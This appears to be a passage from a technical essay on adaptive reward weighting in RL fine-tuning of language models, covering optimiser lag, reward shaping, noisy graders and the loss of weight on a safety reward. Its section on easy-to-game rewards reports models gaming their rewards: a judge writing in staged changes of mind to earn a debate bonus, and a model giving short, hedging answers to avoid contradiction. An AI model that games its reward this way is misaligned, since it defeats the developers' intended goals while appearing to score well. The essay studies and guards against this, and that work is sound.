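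The optimiser is a second source of lag, and GRPO shares it. Adam, a widely used optimiser, moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients, divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. The first average commonly uses a decay rate of 0.9, so ten steps after the reward weights change, 35% of it still comes from gradients computed before the change. The second often uses 0.999 and takes about 700 steps to replace half its contents. If the new reward weights double the gradient's length, steps are still about 76% longer after 100 updates than they were before the change. Normalising the advantages prevents most such changes in length, but not the delay in direction. That delay can also help, because it smooths the effect of reward weights that jump from batch to batch.

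Reused responses are a third source. Many trainers make several updates from one batch. In the experiment that compared SAW with saturation-aware reweighting, Wang and colleagues used batches of 256 and mini-batches of 64, which gives four updates per batch. The weights stay constant during those four updates, so the advantages remain consistent. A trainer that keeps responses for longer should store the full reward vectors and recompute the advantages whenever the weights change. Even then, the responses come from a model trained for the old trade-off, so if the weight on brevity has just increased, the batch may contain few brief responses to learn from.

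These delays follow from how the algorithms work, and their effect on language models with adaptive weights is largely unmeasured. The clearest observed delay is in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulated agent, whose policy switched about 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier crossed the critical value.

### A large fixed weight can also destabilise training

Fixed weights can also cause instability. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software functions for users who write in Spanish. Before this training, the model often chose the right function but filled in its arguments in English. To correct this, they tried tripling the reward on the tokens in argument values.

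| Training | Arguments in the right language | Fully correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| GRPO, weight 1 | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, weight 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% |
| PPO, weight 1 | 71.1% | 45.4% |
| PPO, weight 3 | 50.8% | 25.9% |

The larger weight helped GRPO slightly but made PPO much worse. For each trained model, the table shows the checkpoint that did best on validation data. With a weight of 3, even PPO's best checkpoint was worse than the untrained model.

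Chauhan and colleagues attribute the effect to PPO normalising advantages over the whole batch, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. PPO's value network could also be the cause, and switching to GRPO removes both at once, so the comparison can't separate them. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper reports 45.4% fully correct calls for PPO without the larger weight in one comparison and 58.4% in another.

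This weight was constant and applied to certain tokens rather than to an objective. The experiment therefore shows that PPO can be sensitive to the size of a weight, but it did not directly test the effect of changing one. Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *SAW* tested their adaptive rules with GRPO, so the result suggests caution in applying such rules to PPO.

### Why new weights change the best policy

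Developers can add some kinds of bonus to a reward without changing which policy is best. The standard method is potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state, and gives the model a bonus for each step:

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. When the discounted bonuses are summed over an episode, the potential of each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(starting state) remains. This is the same for every policy that starts there, so the bonus doesn't change how policies rank. The potential can even change during training, as long as the trainer uses the same value for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent entered it.

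For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Without discounting, every complete response to a prompt receives the same total shaping bonus, −Φ(prompt). GRPO cancels this bonus when it subtracts the group mean. Shaping can therefore help only if the training algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

Changing the weights carries no such guarantee. If the weights change by Δw, a response's reward changes by Δw·r, which depends on its scores. In the three-response example, moving the weights from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.8) lowers A's reward by 0.5 and raises C's by 0.5, so C replaces A as the best response. Reweighting is as harmless as shaping only when Δw·r is the same for all responses to a prompt, for instance when they all score the same on the objectives whose weights change.

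A developer who changes the weights only to speed up learning may therefore end up with a different trade-off than intended. The guarantee holds again if the weights eventually return to their intended values and training continues long enough after that, provided the model still produces the responses it needs in order to recover.

### Noise that looks like unfinished learning

Rules based on the rewards' statistics treat spread, or distance from a maximum, as a sign that the model has more to learn. Noise can produce the same statistics, but training doesn't reduce it. Suppose a broken grader passes half of all responses at random, while a second grader measures accuracy correctly. At 50% accuracy, SAW gives both rewards equal weight. At 90% accuracy, it gives the random reward 75% of the weight, because that reward's coefficient of variation is still 1, while the accuracy reward's has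 fallen to 0.33.

Fixed weights reduce this problem but don't solve it. At that point, the random grader's effective weight is 74% under GRPO with equal weights and 96% under SAW with GRPO. Random scores favour no particular behaviour on average, so they do harm mainly by drowning out the useful signal.

GRAB has a related weakness, because it favours rewards that don't correlate with the others. Such a reward may represent a separate goal or consist of random scores, and correlations don't distinguish the two cases.

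Adapting the weights can make training more or less fragile, depending on the method. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the length rewards, DVAO lost more accuracy than plain GDPO, but SAW and the saturation-aware rule lost less.

### Rewards that are easy to game

A model can often raise a reward without doing what its designer wanted. An adaptive rule's response depends on whether it follows progress or distance. The influence rule gives more weight to objectives with large gradients. A loophole that the model can exploit quickly produces a large gradient, so the objective gains weight and the model exploits the loophole faster. SAW and the saturation-aware rule reduce an objective's weight as its score rises, which limits the incentive to continue. But they also treat the gamed objective as mastered, so its weight stays low even though the real goal is unmet.

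This could matter for the discussion reward in AdaReward. Qian and colleagues' judge writes out a debate between imaginary panel members. A debate that reaches the right verdict earns 1.0 if at least one member changes their mind and 0.3 if nobody does. The judge can therefore raise its reward by writing in a change of mind that has no bearing on the verdict. While the average discussion reward is below the target of 0.85, the rule keeps raising that reward's weight towards its maximum.

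Qian and colleagues argue that the debates are genuine because those in which a vote changed reached the correct answer 91.0% of the time on RewardBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with the 50% they would expect from random changes. But the judge was right in 91.3% and 87.5% of all cases on these benchmarks, so staged changes could produce similar figures. Debates may arise mostly on harder cases, which would make the figures stronger evidence of genuine debate. Removing the discussion reward lowered accuracy by about 3 points on each benchmark, so the reward did help, whether or not the model sometimes games it.

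Reward hacking also occurs under fixed weights. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to make models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user regardless of the evidence. They chose fixed weights for five reward terms by experiment. One term rewards a response for not contradicting the answer the model gave before the user applied pressure. A vague response contradicts nothing, so it scores well on this term.

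Without a minimum length, the model began giving short, hedging answers, which averaged fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. Mohsin and colleagues prevented this with supervised training beforehand and a stronger KL penalty, and also included a separate penalty for hedging. Adaptive weighting might have reduced the weight on the exploited term in time, but once all the answers in a group score alike, the advantages are zero and no choice of weights can restore the training signal.

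There is therefore good evidence that models game rewards in general, but that adaptive weights make this worse is an inference from the formulas. A direct test would add a reward with a known loophole and compare how often models exploit it under fixed and adaptive weights.

### When a mastered safety reward loses its weight

Suppose a model passes a safety check on 99% of its responses and answers 50% of questions correctly. The coefficients of variation are 0.10 for safety and 1 for accuracy, so SAW gives safety about 9% of the weight and accuracy 91%. If training for accuracy makes unsafe responses more likely, safety now has little weight to oppose it. As failures return, its weight rises again, but slowly:

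| Safe responses | Safety's weight under SAW | Under the saturation-aware rule, γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9% | 5% |
| 95% | 19% | 15% |
| 90% | 25% | 23% |
| 80% | 33% | 33% |

A simple model shows where this might end. Let f be the share of unsafe responses. Safety training pushes f down with a force equal to the safety weight times f, because only failures give it something to correct. Accuracy training pushes f up with a force of 0.01 times the accuracy weight, while accuracy itself stays at 50%. With fixed equal weights, the two forces balance at f = 1%. Under SAW, the ratio of the safety weight to the accuracy weight is √(f/(1 − f)), so they balance when

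f × √(f/(1 − f)) = 0.01

This gives f = 4.6%. The process doesn't run out of control, but it settles with more than four times as many unsafe responses.

Wang and colleagues often saw more over-long responses and crashing programs with their rule than with GDPO. These are mild versions of the problem, since a few over-long responses are a much smaller loss than a few dangerous ones. The experiments did not include a safety reward, so the decline of one is still an inference, but it is plausible because the formulas treat safety like any other reward.

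The safety score during training can also be misleading. A model may pass 99% of checks because few of the training prompts are likely to elicit harmful responses. The rule then responds to the high score by lowering the weight on safety before the model has learned to handle deliberate attacks.

### Who sets the trade-off?

A developer who fixes the weights at 1 for accuracy and 0.25 for brevity has stated that one point of accuracy is worth four points of brevity. Others can read this exchange rate, criticise it and ask for a different one. With an adaptive rule, the developer chooses a formula, and the exchange rate depends on what happens during the run. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody has to select GRAB's trade-off. This is true when any reasonable balance will do, but not having selected the trade-off is a drawback when someone has to justify it.

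The formula still contains a value judgement. If all prompts have the same statistics, SAW combined with GDPO maximises the product of the average scores. Under that objective, a model with 99% safe responses and 50% accuracy is as good as one with 90% and 55%, because both products are 0.495. Few developers would agree that five points of accuracy are worth ten times as many unsafe responses, and the rule's settings don't show that it makes this trade-off.

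The exchange rate also depends on details that seem unrelated to priorities. Suppose a developer adds harder mathematics problems and accuracy falls from 50% to 20%. Accuracy's coefficient of variation doubles, and SAW lowers safety's weight from 9% to 5%, even though nobody has decided that safety matters less.

One can reply that nominal weights never accurately reflected priorities, because an objective's influence shifts during training even when its weight is fixed. A developer who reads fixed weights as percentages of importance will misjudge what the trainer will do.

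This reply is right about influence, but fixed weights can also keep the ranking of responses consistent. Under GRPO with fixed weights, the scores of two responses to the same prompt always determine which ranks higher, and anyone can check why. SAW can reverse that order from one step to the next, even if the scores stay the same. GDPO can too, even with fixed weights, because its scaling depends on the other responses in the group. Developers therefore lose some control over the ranking when they normalise the rewards separately.

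Specifying the desired result may be better than specifying weights or a formula. People who have never seen the reward function can understand a limit such as "at most 1% unsafe responses", and a Lagrange multiplier can enforce that limit on average if it doesn't oscillate.

### Safeguards

Developers can keep much of the benefit of adaptive weights while protecting an objective that must not decline. The simple model of safety and accuracy gives a rough idea of how some safeguards compare.

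| Weights | Unsafe responses at balance |
|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 1.0% |
| SAW | 4.6% |
| SAW, with safety's share at least 30% | 2.3% |
| SAW, with safety's weight multiplied by 5 | 1.6% |
| SAW, with safety's weight multiplied by 10 | 1.0% |
| SAW, frozen when 1% of responses were unsafe | 10% |

A floor should apply to an objective's share of the total weight, not its raw weight. AdaReward keeps the format weight at 1 or more, but the other three weights can rise to 10, 4 and 4, so format's share could in principle fall to 1/19, or about 5%.

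SAW multiplies each adaptive weight by a priority constant that the developer chooses. The adaptive rule doesn't cancel this priority, because scaling a reward doesn't change its coefficient of variation. But the constant only scales safety's weight, which still shrinks as failures become rare. A floor keeps the weight from falling below a set minimum, however rare failures become. The strongest protection is to leave safety out of the adaptive rule and give it a fixed weight or an explicit limit.

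Logging makes the other safeguards possible. A useful log contains the full reward vectors, the weights at each step, the effective weights and the share of groups in which each reward varies. With these, a developer can see whether a safety reward is losing influence before the average score changes. The developer can also use the scores to detect a rise in failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, the rate measured in a batch of 1,024 independent responses has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so a measured rate of 2% is unlikely to be chance. The margin should be somewhat wider if the batch includes several responses to the same prompt, because those are not independent. Training prompts may be too easy, so the developer should also test saved models on attacks that the rule never uses.

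Freezing the weights late in training gives the value network and the optimiser time to catch up, and the final model is trained for a known exchange rate. But freezing at the wrong time can increase failures. In the simple model, freezing SAW's weights while only 1% of responses are unsafe locks in a low weight for safety, and failures rise to 10%. If the developer waits until the weights have settled, failures stay at 4.6%. If only the feedback was holding the model inside a dent in the front, freezing can also let the model drift towards one end. Developers should therefore freeze the weights at their average over many recent steps, check that the protected objectives have an acceptable share, and monitor every score until the run ends.
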